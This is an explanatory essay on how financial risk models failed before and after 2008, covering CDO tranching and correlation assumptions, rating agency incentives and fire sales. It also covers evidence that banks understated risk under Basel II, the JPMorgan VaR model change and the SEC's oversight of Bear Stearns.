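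Larger pools produce a larger share of safe securities. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the tranches fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the money is in claims that are safer than any of the bonds. Coval and colleagues cite figures from the rating agency Fitch showing that about 60% of such products worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

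### Tranches of tranches

The process left many mezzanine tranches with middling ratings. Investment banks combined tranches from different mortgage pools into a new pool and cut that into tranches as well. A pool of bonds, loans or other debts divided in this way is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and a CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Most CDOs of mortgage securities were in effect CDO-squareds, since the securities they contained were already tranches. By 2006, other structured products backed 55% of CDOs by value, up from 2.6% in 1998.

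To extend the two-bond example to this second step, suppose the junior tranches of two separate pools each fail 19% of the time, and a new senior tranche built from them fails only if both do. If the pools are independent, the new tranche fails 3.6% of the time, which makes it safer than the original bonds even though it is built from the riskiest parts of the two pools. If the two junior tranches always fail together, it fails 19% of the time.

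Coval and colleagues measured how errors grow in a larger simulation. They created 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would lose half its value if it did. Each CDO had a junior tranche that absorbed losses up to 6% of the portfolio, a mezzanine tranche for losses between 6% and 12%, and a senior tranche for the rest. They combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into three tranches at the same boundaries. The table shows the ratings, without plus or minus signs, that the tranches would deserve if the true default probability were higher than 5%.

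| True default probability | CDO mezzanine | CDO senior | CDO-squared mezzanine | CDO-squared senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as assumed) | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |

If bonds' probability of default were 7.5% instead of the estimated 5%, a single bond's rating would fall only two notches, from BB+ to BB−, but the rating of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche would fall from AAA to the lowest investment grade. At 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff, while the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO would lose 0.01%.

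The senior tranche of the CDO-squared keeps its AAA rating through two increases in the default probability and then falls straight to B because each mezzanine tranche covers only a narrow band of losses. At a default probability of 5%, the average pool loses 2.5% of its value, well short of the 6% at which the mezzanine tranche starts to lose money. At 10%, the average loss is 5%, and a slightly worse outcome is enough to reach the tranche. At 12.5%, the average loss is 6.25%, just past the boundary, and on average nearly half of the 40 tranches lose money at once. Anyone who tested the senior tranche's rating against a moderate error in the default probability would have found it robust.

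The simulation also makes the generous assumption that bonds in different pools default independently. If all 40 pools performed identically, combining their mezzanine tranches would spread no risk. Mortgage pools were closer to this case than to independence, because many contained loans from the same regions and years.

### One number for how loans fail together

To rate a tranche, an analyst needs to know how likely every possible number of defaults is. The standard tool was the Gaussian copula, which the statistician David Li adapted to credit markets in 2000. A copula is a rule for combining separate probabilities into joint ones. In its simplest form, the Gaussian version is the model behind Basel II's formula for loans, with ρ in the place of R. It gives each loan a hidden score

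X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

where M stands for the economy and Z for the borrower's own luck, both with a standard normal distribution, and the loan defaults if X falls below its threshold. A computer draws M once and Z for every loan, counts the defaults, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of runs in which losses reach a tranche is its estimated probability of failure.

The Basel Committee fixed the correlation for company loans, but for a mortgage CDO someone at a rating agency or bank had to choose it. The results depend heavily on that choice. When Coval and colleagues raised the correlation setting in their simulation from 0.20 to 0.60, the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche lost 25% of its expected payoff and its rating fell from AAA to C. (They describe the setting as the correlation between defaults. But their published default probabilities fit a much weaker link, in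 which 0.20 is the weight on M and ρ is only 0.04. The tranches' original ratings therefore depended on bonds having very little in common.)

Modelers cannot determine the correlation ρ from data on good years alone. Suppose about 3% of borrowers default in a typical year. A default probability of 3.3% with a correlation of 0.05 and a default probability of 5.8% with a correlation of 0.30 both fit this rate. In the worst year of a century, 9% of borrowers default under the first pair of values and 36% under the second. Data from ten unrelated years would help distinguish the two pairs, because default rates vary more from year to year when correlation is high. Ten years of a single housing boom help less, because they are closer to one draw of M than to ten.

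Rising house prices also hide the link between borrowers. Someone who loses a job while prices are rising can sell the house or refinance, and the lender gets its money back. The remaining defaults come from personal misfortunes and look unrelated. When prices fall, borrowers who owe more than their houses are worth all lose these options at the same time.

Data were especially thin on subprime mortgages, which were loans to borrowers too risky for the government-sponsored buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Annual subprime lending grew from 97 billion dollars in 1996 to about 600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans were too new to have been through a downturn. Relying on a longer history could also lead to errors. Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, described a conference call in March 2007 in which Fitch told his colleague that its model assumed house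 prices would keep rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for a long time. The account comes from a sceptical investor, but it suggests that Fitch's analysts knew what conditions would make their model fail and had not considered them likely.

### When lenders adapt to the model

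Another error came from the estimates for single loans. Statistical default models use recorded facts, mainly a credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, to predict whether a borrower will repay. A loan officer can also learn things missing from these records, which economists call soft information. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of how secure a borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming.

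A lender that sells its loans has less reason to collect soft information than one that keeps them, because the buyer cannot verify it and pays only for what is on record. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested whether this changed lending as the sale of subprime loans became common. Using loans made between 1997 and 2006, they measured how much of the variation in interest rates was explained by the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The share rose from 3% to almost 50%, which fits their argument that lenders had stopped using other information.

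They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of them, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6%. For 2006 loans, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. Updating the model every year with the latest loans reduced that error to 15.1 points.

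Rajan and colleagues found that falling house prices explain only part of the model's error. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When they added the actual change in prices after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, about half the error remained. The errors were largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low credit scores, small down payments and, from 2003 on, little documentation of their income. For loans from 1999 and 2000, before the large increase in sales, a model fitted to the preceding years had an average error close to zero.

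The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The same thing happened with credit scores. Borrowers with a score of 620 defaulted more often when no loan officer had turned away the doubtful applicants with that score. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) write that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported variables, even if unreported ones pointed to a weaker borrower. They warn that market participants can undermine regulation that relies on models to predict default.

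Later evidence shows that loan sales cannot be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including many that lenders kept. The market for securities backed by private pools of risky mortgages had collapsed around 2008, yet models still predicted badly when applied to loans from years other than those they were fitted to. Both the traditional statistical method and a machine-learning method, the random forest, had this problem. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the relationship between what is known when a loan is made and what later happens to borrowers and house prices. Fitting the models to a mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional method more stable but did little for the random forest.

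The two findings are compatible. Default models are fragile even when lenders behave the same way, and in the years before 2007 lenders' behaviour probably made the errors worse. The comparison between loans with full and little documentation is the best evidence for the second effect, though it is valid only if both groups of borrowers were equally sensitive to a weaker economy. In either case, a bank could not protect itself by buying loans from many lenders, because the recorded facts had become less reliable for predicting default across the whole market.

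### Pools that a buyer cannot check

Even with a correct model, a buyer may be unable to tell an honest set of pools from a rigged one. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) proves a version of this claim with tools from computer science. In it, a seller owns many classes of loans, where a class might be loans from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The seller knows that some classes are worthless, or "lemons", and the buyer knows only roughly how many there are. The seller divides the loans among many pools and, for each pool, sells a security that pays in full unless defaults exceed a threshold.

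A few bad loans concentrated in one pool can make such a security far more likely to fail. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each of which defaults half the time, and the security fails if more than 65 default. With ordinary loans, the security fails about once in a thousand times. If the seller replaces 20 of them with lemons that always default, it fails more than one time in ten. The seller can therefore do far more damage by concentrating the lemons in some pools than by spreading them evenly.

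A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the rigging by checking whether any group of classes appears suspiciously often in any group of pools. But there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000. The buyer's task is equivalent to the hidden dense subgraph problem, which is to find a small, unusually well-connected group in a large random network. Computer scientists believe no method can solve its hard cases in a practical amount of time. If they are right, publishing the contents of every pool would not help, and in some versions of the model the buyer could not prove the rigging even after the losses.

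The result depends on that belief, which nobody has proved, and it does not show that any seller rigged pools in this way. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would be difficult to test on historical data. They also show that, in their simple setting, sellers could design securities that resist tampering. The 2011 magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a cruder case. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Goldman Sachs and an investor who was betting against mortgages had worked together to select particularly bad ones for Goldman's Abacus securities. Two banks that bought the securities without knowing this lost almost a billion dollars within months. Simple disclosure would have warned these buyers, without any hard computation.

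The theory matters more for regulation than for explaining 2008, when the models' inputs were wrong anyway. It suggests there may be a limit to what an examiner can learn, even from complete data and a correct model, if the seller knows more about the loans. According to the magazine version, the rating agencies used fairly simple simulations that did not test for rigging of this kind.

### The rating agencies as outside checkers

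Rating agencies outside the selling bank judged these securities for investors and regulators. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch had rated corporate bonds for decades, and they graded tranches on the same scale. Bank regulators tied capital requirements to these grades. Coval and colleagues report that banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade securities. An error in an agency's model could therefore lower the capital required of every bank that held the affected tranche.

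The agencies were used to rating single companies, which they could assess one at a time without estimating how defaults were correlated. Their rating scale also required great precision, since the ten investment grades in Fitch's historical data cover annual default rates from only 0.02% to 0.75%. For CDOs, all three agencies used versions of the copula, in software that Coval and colleagues describe as popular and off-the-shelf. Fitch let anyone download a spreadsheet version of its model. An investment bank could therefore work out the rating before it approached the agency and adjust the tranches until they just qualified. The agencies and the sellers had separate owners, but sellers could design securities using the model that the agencies relied on to check them.

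The seller also paid for the rating. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products and 32% from corporate bonds. Joseph Mason and Joshua Rosner argued in 2007 that to rate these products, the agencies practically had to join the team selling them. A committee of central bankers at the BIS had concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest was probably no worse than for ordinary bonds, and that agencies would protect their reputations.

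The ratings then failed on a large scale. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those it had initially rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches from such CDOs that Merrill Lynch arranged that year, 27 were later downgraded to junk. A downgrade is not a default, but market prices also fell. An index of BBB mortgage securities from early 2007 dropped from a peak of about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

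Evidence supports both conflict of interest and honest error as explanations. In 2008 the SEC published internal messages from one rating agency in which an analyst complained that the model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk and that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager there hoped that everyone would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. These employees did not trust their model, but a few messages cannot show how common their view was.

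However, Moody's admitted in 2008 that a programming error had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. Regulators and investors, who were not paid by issuers, also overlooked how strongly CDOs magnify small errors. The investment banks that arranged the deals ended up with hundreds of billions of dollars of bad assets, which suggests that they believed the assets were sound. But this is weak evidence, because some were loans and securities that the banks had not yet managed to sell.

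Issuers had paid for corporate bond ratings for years without comparable failures, so this conflict of interest alone does not fully explain what went wrong. It could influence tranche ratings more because they depended on a correlation that nobody could observe, which let an agency choose a favourable value without contradicting any data. Errors that made ratings too strict would have lost an agency business and drawn complaints from issuers, while errors that made them too generous brought in fees. Honest mistakes that favoured issuers could therefore go uncorrected more often, even if no analyst intended to please a client.

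### From one product to the whole market

*Banks relied too much on ratings, supervisors say*, an article in the trade publication Risk, describes a report in which regulators from five countries compared large financial firms after the first losses. The firms that did better in late 2007 had doubted the ratings of complex securities and built their own expertise to assess them. The firms that did worse often had adequate methods for judging credit in other parts of their business but had not applied them to these securities. Some of them used the price history of top-rated corporate bonds to estimate the volatility of the safest CDO tranches, which had little price history of their own.

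Holding many different tranches did not protect banks. Pooling mortgages removes the effect of individual borrowers' luck but leaves the risk they all share, so a senior tranche loses money almost only when the economy does very badly. Coval and colleagues compare such a tranche to a catastrophe bond for the economy. A company's bond with the same rating, by contrast, may fail in a good year because of bad management. If two banks each bought senior tranches from 50 different pools, all of their tranches therefore carried nearly the same risk.

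The models also affected the market they described. Because ratings made tranches look safer than they were, investors accepted low returns on them, and home buyers got cheap credit. Coval and colleagues argue that this fed the rise in house prices. Rising prices kept defaults low, so the next year's data seemed to confirm the ratings. An outside analyst with the same data would also have concluded that the tranches were safe.

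The process runs much faster in reverse. Suppose a fund has 4 million of its own capital behind assets of 100 million, and its lenders require capital of at least 4% of assets. If prices fall by 1%, its capital drops to 3 million. That supports only 75 million of assets, so the fund has to sell 24 million. If its sales push prices down by another 1%, it must sell a further 18 million. A model that estimates risk from past prices counts only the loss from the first fall. When many firms hold the same assets with borrowed money, most of the loss may come from the selling that follows.

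Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had roughly this ratio of capital to assets at the start of 1998. Its partners included Robert Merton, whose work underlies the Basel II formula. The fund bet that price gaps between similar securities would narrow, and it spread these bets over many countries and markets that had moved largely independently in the past. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors everywhere wanted the safest and most easily sold assets, and the gaps widened together. The bets had become correlated largely because the same kind of investor owned them. The trading desks of large banks had copied many of LTCM's positions and were selling them too. The fund lost more than 4 billion dollars that year, and in September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 financial firms that put in about 3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

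In August 2007 something similar happened to funds that choose shares by statistical rules, including the Goldman Sachs funds whose losses David Viniar described as moves of 25 standard deviations. Many of these funds lost heavily from 7 to 9 August, although the stock market moved much less, and prices rebounded sharply on 10 August. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reproduced the pattern by running a simple trading rule on public share prices. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that this had hurt other funds with similar holdings. They could not confirm this because funds keep their positions secret, but the quick rebound is hard to explain by bad news about the companies.

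In both episodes the pressure came from borrowed money and shared positions. This mechanism differs from the one O'Brien and Szerszen doubted, in which banks sell because their VaR figures have risen. It can work within days, even among firms that use different software, as long as they have made the same trades.

An examiner who checks one firm's model cannot see this risk, because it depends on what other firms own and how much they have borrowed. The better firms in the regulators' comparison had one check that did not depend on shared models. They sold a small part of their holdings to find out what buyers would pay. Such a sale can show that buyers won't pay the model's price, but not what the rest of the holding would fetch when every other owner is selling too.

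## How firms' incentives lower the risks they report

Banks must hold more capital when they estimate higher risks, so they gain from modelling errors only when those errors understate risk. The capital formula in Basel II leaves a margin for modelling errors, which would limit the harm if the errors were random.

A bank can lower its reported risk, and so its required capital, without falsifying anything. Suppose five competent teams each build a model for the same group of companies, whose true probability of default is 1%. None of the models is biased, but data are limited, so the estimates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The mean of the five will be close to 1%, but the lowest will be about 0.77% on average. Using 0.77% instead of 1% cuts the capital required for an unsecured company loan by roughly 9%. The bank can defend the lowest estimate to the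 regulator because the model behind it is as sound as the other four.

Some evidence suggests that banks choose methods that lower the risk they report. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks calculate risk and found that the reported figure varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data history. Banks with little equity, the shareholder funding that makes up most of a bank's capital, chose less conservative methods.

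An examiner who sees one low estimate cannot tell whether the bank selected it or made an honest mistake, but the two causes leave different patterns across many estimates. Economists have looked at whether underestimates are larger on loans whose estimates affect the bank's capital requirement, and whether they grow when the bank runs short of capital. Neither pattern has an obvious explanation if the errors are honest.

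### Loans that counted and loans that did not

The most detailed evidence on lending comes from *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), which uses the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use internal ratings when Basel II took effect in 2007. These were the largest banks, and they held about half of the loans. Because the regulator approved their models one portfolio at a time, they switched their lending gradually, over up to five years.

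In the meantime, each of these banks had two groups of company loans. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement. Loans in the other portfolios kept the standard risk weight until the regulator approved their models. The table compares the two groups at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Approved portfolios | Portfolios awaiting approval |
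|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate (range over the five years) | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the internal-ratings formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Average loss rate recorded | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks rated the loans in approved portfolios as safer, yet more of them defaulted. In the 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If the capital formula had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

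The estimates for approved portfolios were still too low in every year to 2012, although the German economy recovered after early 2009. A recession could explain only a year or two of low estimates. The same banks' estimates for the loans awaiting approval were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The two groups might also have contained different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that had loans from two of these banks, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was not. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because a German company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital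 requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The order of approval is unlikely to explain the difference. Banks could not move individual loans between the groups, and they had to begin with the models that had the most data and the best record. The approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default, so their estimates should have been more accurate. Banks may still have put forward models that happened to produce low estimates, but that would also be a response to the same incentive.

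Within the approved portfolios, the errors were largest where the bank had the most to gain. Banks with less capital, and banks for which lending was a larger part of the business, reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same period. The gap was also wider under the advanced version of the internal-ratings approach, which lets the bank estimate more of the inputs.

When a portfolio moved to the new rules, banks' risk estimates for companies already in it did not change significantly. For loans made in the 12 months after the reform, however, the estimates fell short by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the 12 months before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people have a reason to aim for it. They say their results do not demonstrate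 fraud. Loan officers may have started to favour borrowers whom the model rated as better risks than they were, much as subprime lenders did when loan buyers set prices using only recorded facts.

The lower requirements also shifted lending towards the 45 banks, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. The increase was greatest for companies with low estimated default probabilities. Basel II was meant to steer banks towards safe companies, but the estimates understated risk the most on loans to the companies with low estimates. Cheaper credit may have benefited borrowers, but Behn and colleagues did not weigh that benefit against the loss of safety.

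### What the banks charged

The interest rates in the last row of the table suggest that the banks knew about the risk. A lender charges more when it expects more defaults. A loan that needs less capital is also cheaper for the bank to make, so at equal risk its rate should be the same or lower. Yet the banks charged 0.9 percentage points more on the loans that their models rated as safer. The rates also predicted which loans would default better than the reported probabilities did. The use test in Basel II was meant to stop banks from reporting one set of risk estimates to regulators and using another for their own decisions, but the banks appear to have done this when they set interest rates.

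The interest rates in this evidence are estimates, because banks do not report rates to the register. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and each company's total interest payments. They could do this for only 11,759 yearly observations, although the estimates closely matched actual rates in a small sample where both were available. The difference of 0.9 points is also an average across different companies. For loans to the same company, rates on the approved side were similar or higher. Even similar rates are hard to reconcile with an estimated default probability a quarter lower, but competition can push lenders' rates together even when they disagree about the risk.

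A bank may have known more about a borrower's risk than it told the regulator, even if nobody reported a number they believed to be false. The staff who set loan prices may have judged the borrower by what they had seen of its management, while a separate department ran the model on its accounts. The effect on the adequacy of the bank's capital is the same as if it had deliberately underreported the risk.

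A later outside review is consistent with this. In 2013 the European Central Bank examined the assets of 25 German banks, which held most of the loans in the sample. The banks then had to set aside about 3 billion euros more for losses on company loans. Banks with a larger share of lending under internal ratings tended to need larger adjustments, though the correlation was only 0.33.

### Trading desks short of capital

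VaR models can be tested faster than default estimates. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main data cover 497 bank-quarters between 2002 and 2013.

If VaR is accurate, the number of exceptions should not depend on how much risk a bank takes or how little capital it has, because a bank that takes more risk also reports a higher VaR. A bank that understates its VaR can hold less capital now but may face a penalty later if exceptions accumulate. This trade-off is most attractive when capital is scarce, because the bank may find it easier to raise money by the time the penalty arrives.

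Banks had more exceptions after their capital fell. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter; the average across all banks and quarters was 0.54. The calculation compares each bank with its own average and adjusts for conditions that affected all banks in that quarter, so a permanently weak modelling team or a general market shock cannot explain the result. The relationship was strongest when the financial system was under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed, the same drop was associated with more than four additional exceptions.

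Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its VaR by about 20%, which cut its capital for market risk by a fifth. In 2008 that capital averaged 4.1% of these banks' Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, so the saving was less than 1% of Tier 1 capital for an average bank. It could have approached 3% at the most trading-heavy bank.

A model that is slow to adjust could produce the same pattern even if the bank is not trying to save capital. In a turbulent market, the bank can take heavy losses that reduce its equity, then have more exceptions the next quarter because its VaR still has not caught up. UBS, which is in the sample, fits this description. Begley and colleagues reply that banks update their models regularly, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaR at large American banks took months to adjust.

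Their better answer uses the zones of the Basel backtest, in which penalties begin at five exceptions a year. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the penalty-free green zone if it reports carefully. A bank with four or more will probably face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less reason to avoid another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. In a narrower comparison, banks with four to seven exceptions averaged 2.48, and those with two or three averaged 0.50.

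A model's quality should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four, so the size of this jump supports the incentive explanation. However, only 24 observations lie on the upper side of the threshold. Exceptions also cluster in time, so banks with several recent ones were likely to have more in any case. The test makes an honest explanation less plausible but does not rule it out.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

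Several banks each fund a share of a syndicated loan, so their risk estimates for the same loan can be compared directly. American regulators collect such estimates from large banks that take part. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used 15 banks' reports from 2010 to 2013. For each loan and quarter, they compared each bank's estimated default probability with the median of the banks reporting on it. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

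Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability that their borrowers would default. A Tier 1 ratio (Tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower went with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Over whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point. On a typical loan in the data, reducing the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from about 90% to 75%. Because lower estimates raise a bank's reported ratio, the calculation alone would have linked lower estimates to higher ratios.

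Plosser and Santos could test more innocent explanations than most studies:

- Poor modelling skill would produce errors in both directions, whereas the weaker banks' estimates were consistently lower.
- A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and sincerely expect few defaults. But the relationship remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude.
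- A selective bank might join only those loans that it considers safer than other banks do. The relationship held after they allowed for how many loans each bank joined. It also held for newly made loans at the lead banks, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees.

The relationship was weaker for companies listed on a stock exchange, where public information leaves a bank less room for judgement. Loan prices showed the same pattern as in Germany. At banks with less capital, the reported default probabilities explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, so those banks apparently priced loans using information missing from their reports. This part of the evidence comes from only eight banks.

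Plosser and Santos measured bias by comparing a bank's risk estimates with other banks' estimates rather than with actual defaults. If most banks were too optimistic about a borrower, the median risk estimate was also too low, and a bank could match it and still underestimate the risk. The German study avoids this problem because it uses data on defaults.

The two studies also disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the strongest link with capital for risky ones. Both explain their findings by the shape of the same capital formula. According to Behn and colleagues, a small reduction in a low estimate saves a lot of capital, whereas Plosser and Santos point out that a high estimate needs a larger reduction to save a given amount. Because the formula is used to explain opposite findings,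 it adds little support to either. Part of the disagreement may come from how the differences are measured. The German test uses proportional differences and the American one uses percentage points, which tend to be larger for risky borrowers.

### Innocent reasons for disagreement

Banks' risk estimates can differ widely without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the estimates that nine large American banks assigned to syndicated loans. The default probabilities differed substantially, but only a few banks set them consistently above or below the median. Many more did so for loss given default. Consistent differences in loss given default are easier to justify, because one bank may really recover more from a failed borrower than another. Such differences in recovery may also explain why Plosser and Santos found the link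 with capital for default probabilities but not for loss given default.

Banks also fit their models to their own past borrowers, who may have been unusually lucky or concentrated in one industry. Regulators in some countries set minimum values for certain estimates or require larger safety margins, so two banks with the same loans can report different risk weights even when both follow the rules.

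The Basel Committee tried to separate these causes by giving banks identical portfolios. Its exercises with trading portfolios produced widely differing capital figures. For a 2013 report on lending, the Committee gave 32 large banks a common set of borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky the whole group was. The Committee then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from a 10% benchmark if its risk weights moved to the median. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 banks, but as much as two points in either direction for the outliers.

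The same report compared the actual portfolios of about 100 banks and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their risk weights to real differences in their assets. A bank's low average risk weight therefore often reflects the assets it holds rather than manipulation. Having banks assess an identical portfolio removes differences in assets as an explanation, but their estimates may still differ because of data and national practice. Unusually low estimates in such an exercise do not establish a motive on their own, since the bank may be short of capital or may have seen few defaults.

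### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

Unlike these studies, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, can follow a single model from its design to its approval, using the bank's internal documents and emails. The case concerns JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out and also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default.

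In January 2012 this portfolio pushed the office above its VaR limit, and the whole bank exceeded its limit too. The bank's chief executive approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit while the office waited for a new VaR model. When the office began using the new model at the end of the month, its VaR fell from 132 million dollars to 66 million and the breach ended, although the positions had not become safer. The traders kept adding to them, and the face value of the portfolio rose from 51 billion dollars at the end of 2011 to 157 billion three months later. Begley and colleagues put the eventual losses at about 6.2 billion dollars.

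The office had argued that the old model overstated its risk. That view was defensible, and it can be hard to tell whether a firm is changing a model to correct it or to report less risk. But the bank checked the new model poorly. The office pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly, and they approved the model even though it ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. The bank later discovered that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from 67 million dollars to 129 million.

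The faulty formula was probably an honest mistake, but the people best placed to notice it had no reason to complain, as with rating errors that favoured issuers. The immediate benefit was more room under an internal limit. The office was also under pressure to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and the subcommittee found emails about adjusting models for that purpose.

In January the bank told its regulator, the OCC, that it had exceeded its VaR limit and that a new model would soon lower the figure. The OCC's examiners did not ask why, and began to investigate the portfolio only after newspapers reported on the trades in April.

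## Why regulators who saw the warnings did not act

The OCC failed to question JPMorgan about its broken VaR limit in 2012, and regulators had passed over similar information before the 2008 crisis. Their files from those years describe large firms with untested models, weak stress tests and, at one investment bank, a growing stock of mortgage securities. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, conceded that regulators "did not identify and remedy many of those weaknesses in a timely way". Better information would help regulators identify weaknesses, but those who see a weakness and leave it alone need a stronger reason to act.

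Bear Stearns, an American investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, is a good case for telling the two apart because an auditor later read the internal memos of the staff who oversaw the bank.

### A voluntary programme for investment banks

Bear Stearns was the smallest of five large investment banks whose parent companies had no main regulator. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers and for the firm, but it had no explicit legal authority over the rest of the group. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, under which a firm could agree to let the SEC oversee the whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its capital with the firm's own models instead of the SEC's standard rule.

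The firms also had reason to join because the European Union had decided to restrict the European business of American securities firms unless a home regulator oversaw the whole group.

After the collapse, a senator asked for an audit, which the SEC Office of Inspector General published in September 2008 as *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*. The auditors hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, to review the staff's memos and the firms' filings. They found that only about 13 people monitored the firms, working in teams of three, mainly through regular meetings and informal discussions. Another seven carried out inspections.

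The SEC was supposed to inspect each firm before admitting it, to check that its risk management worked as described, but it approved four of the five before finishing the inspections. At Bear Stearns, examiners had found that the firm did not keep the working papers of its internal audits, and SEC staff had agreed to settle this before approval. The SEC admitted the firm in November 2005. The staff believed that Bear Stearns had since fixed the problem, but they never verified it.

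Nobody at the SEC inspected the firm's group-wide risk management again. In March 2007 the SEC moved responsibility for these inspections from one office to another, and each office assumed that following up the old findings was the other's job. The programme's rules also required outside auditors to report on each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do this instead. The Inspector General found no authority for the change.

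### What the SEC's staff knew

The staff had learned a good deal from their meetings with Bear Stearns. The table compares what they knew with what they required the firm to do about it.

| What the staff knew | What they required |
|---|---|
| The firm's concentration in mortgage securities had grown for years and sometimes exceeded its own internal limits | No reduction and no cap |
| Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity | No reduction; the programme had no leverage limit |
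| Risk managers had not formally reviewed the mortgage models in time, were short of staff and at times lacked expertise in mortgages | No limit on mortgage trading until the reviews were done |
| VaR left out the risk of wider credit spreads on some mortgage securities | No sign that they discussed the firm's proposed stress tests of this risk before 2007 |
| The firm had lent heavily to one of its own failing hedge funds | No sign of pressure to hold significantly more capital against the loan |

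A credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand for holding a risky security instead of a government bond, and the security's price falls when the spread widens. Bear Stearns' VaR models did not capture the risk of spreads widening for prime and near-prime mortgages not backed by the government-sponsored agencies. In its 2005 application, the firm proposed stress tests that would have covered this risk. Kyle found no document showing that the firm ran these tests, or that the SEC's staff raised them again, before 2007. He doubted that the firm could have run them properly in 2005, since its models did not account for house prices, borrowers' credit scores or rates of late payment.

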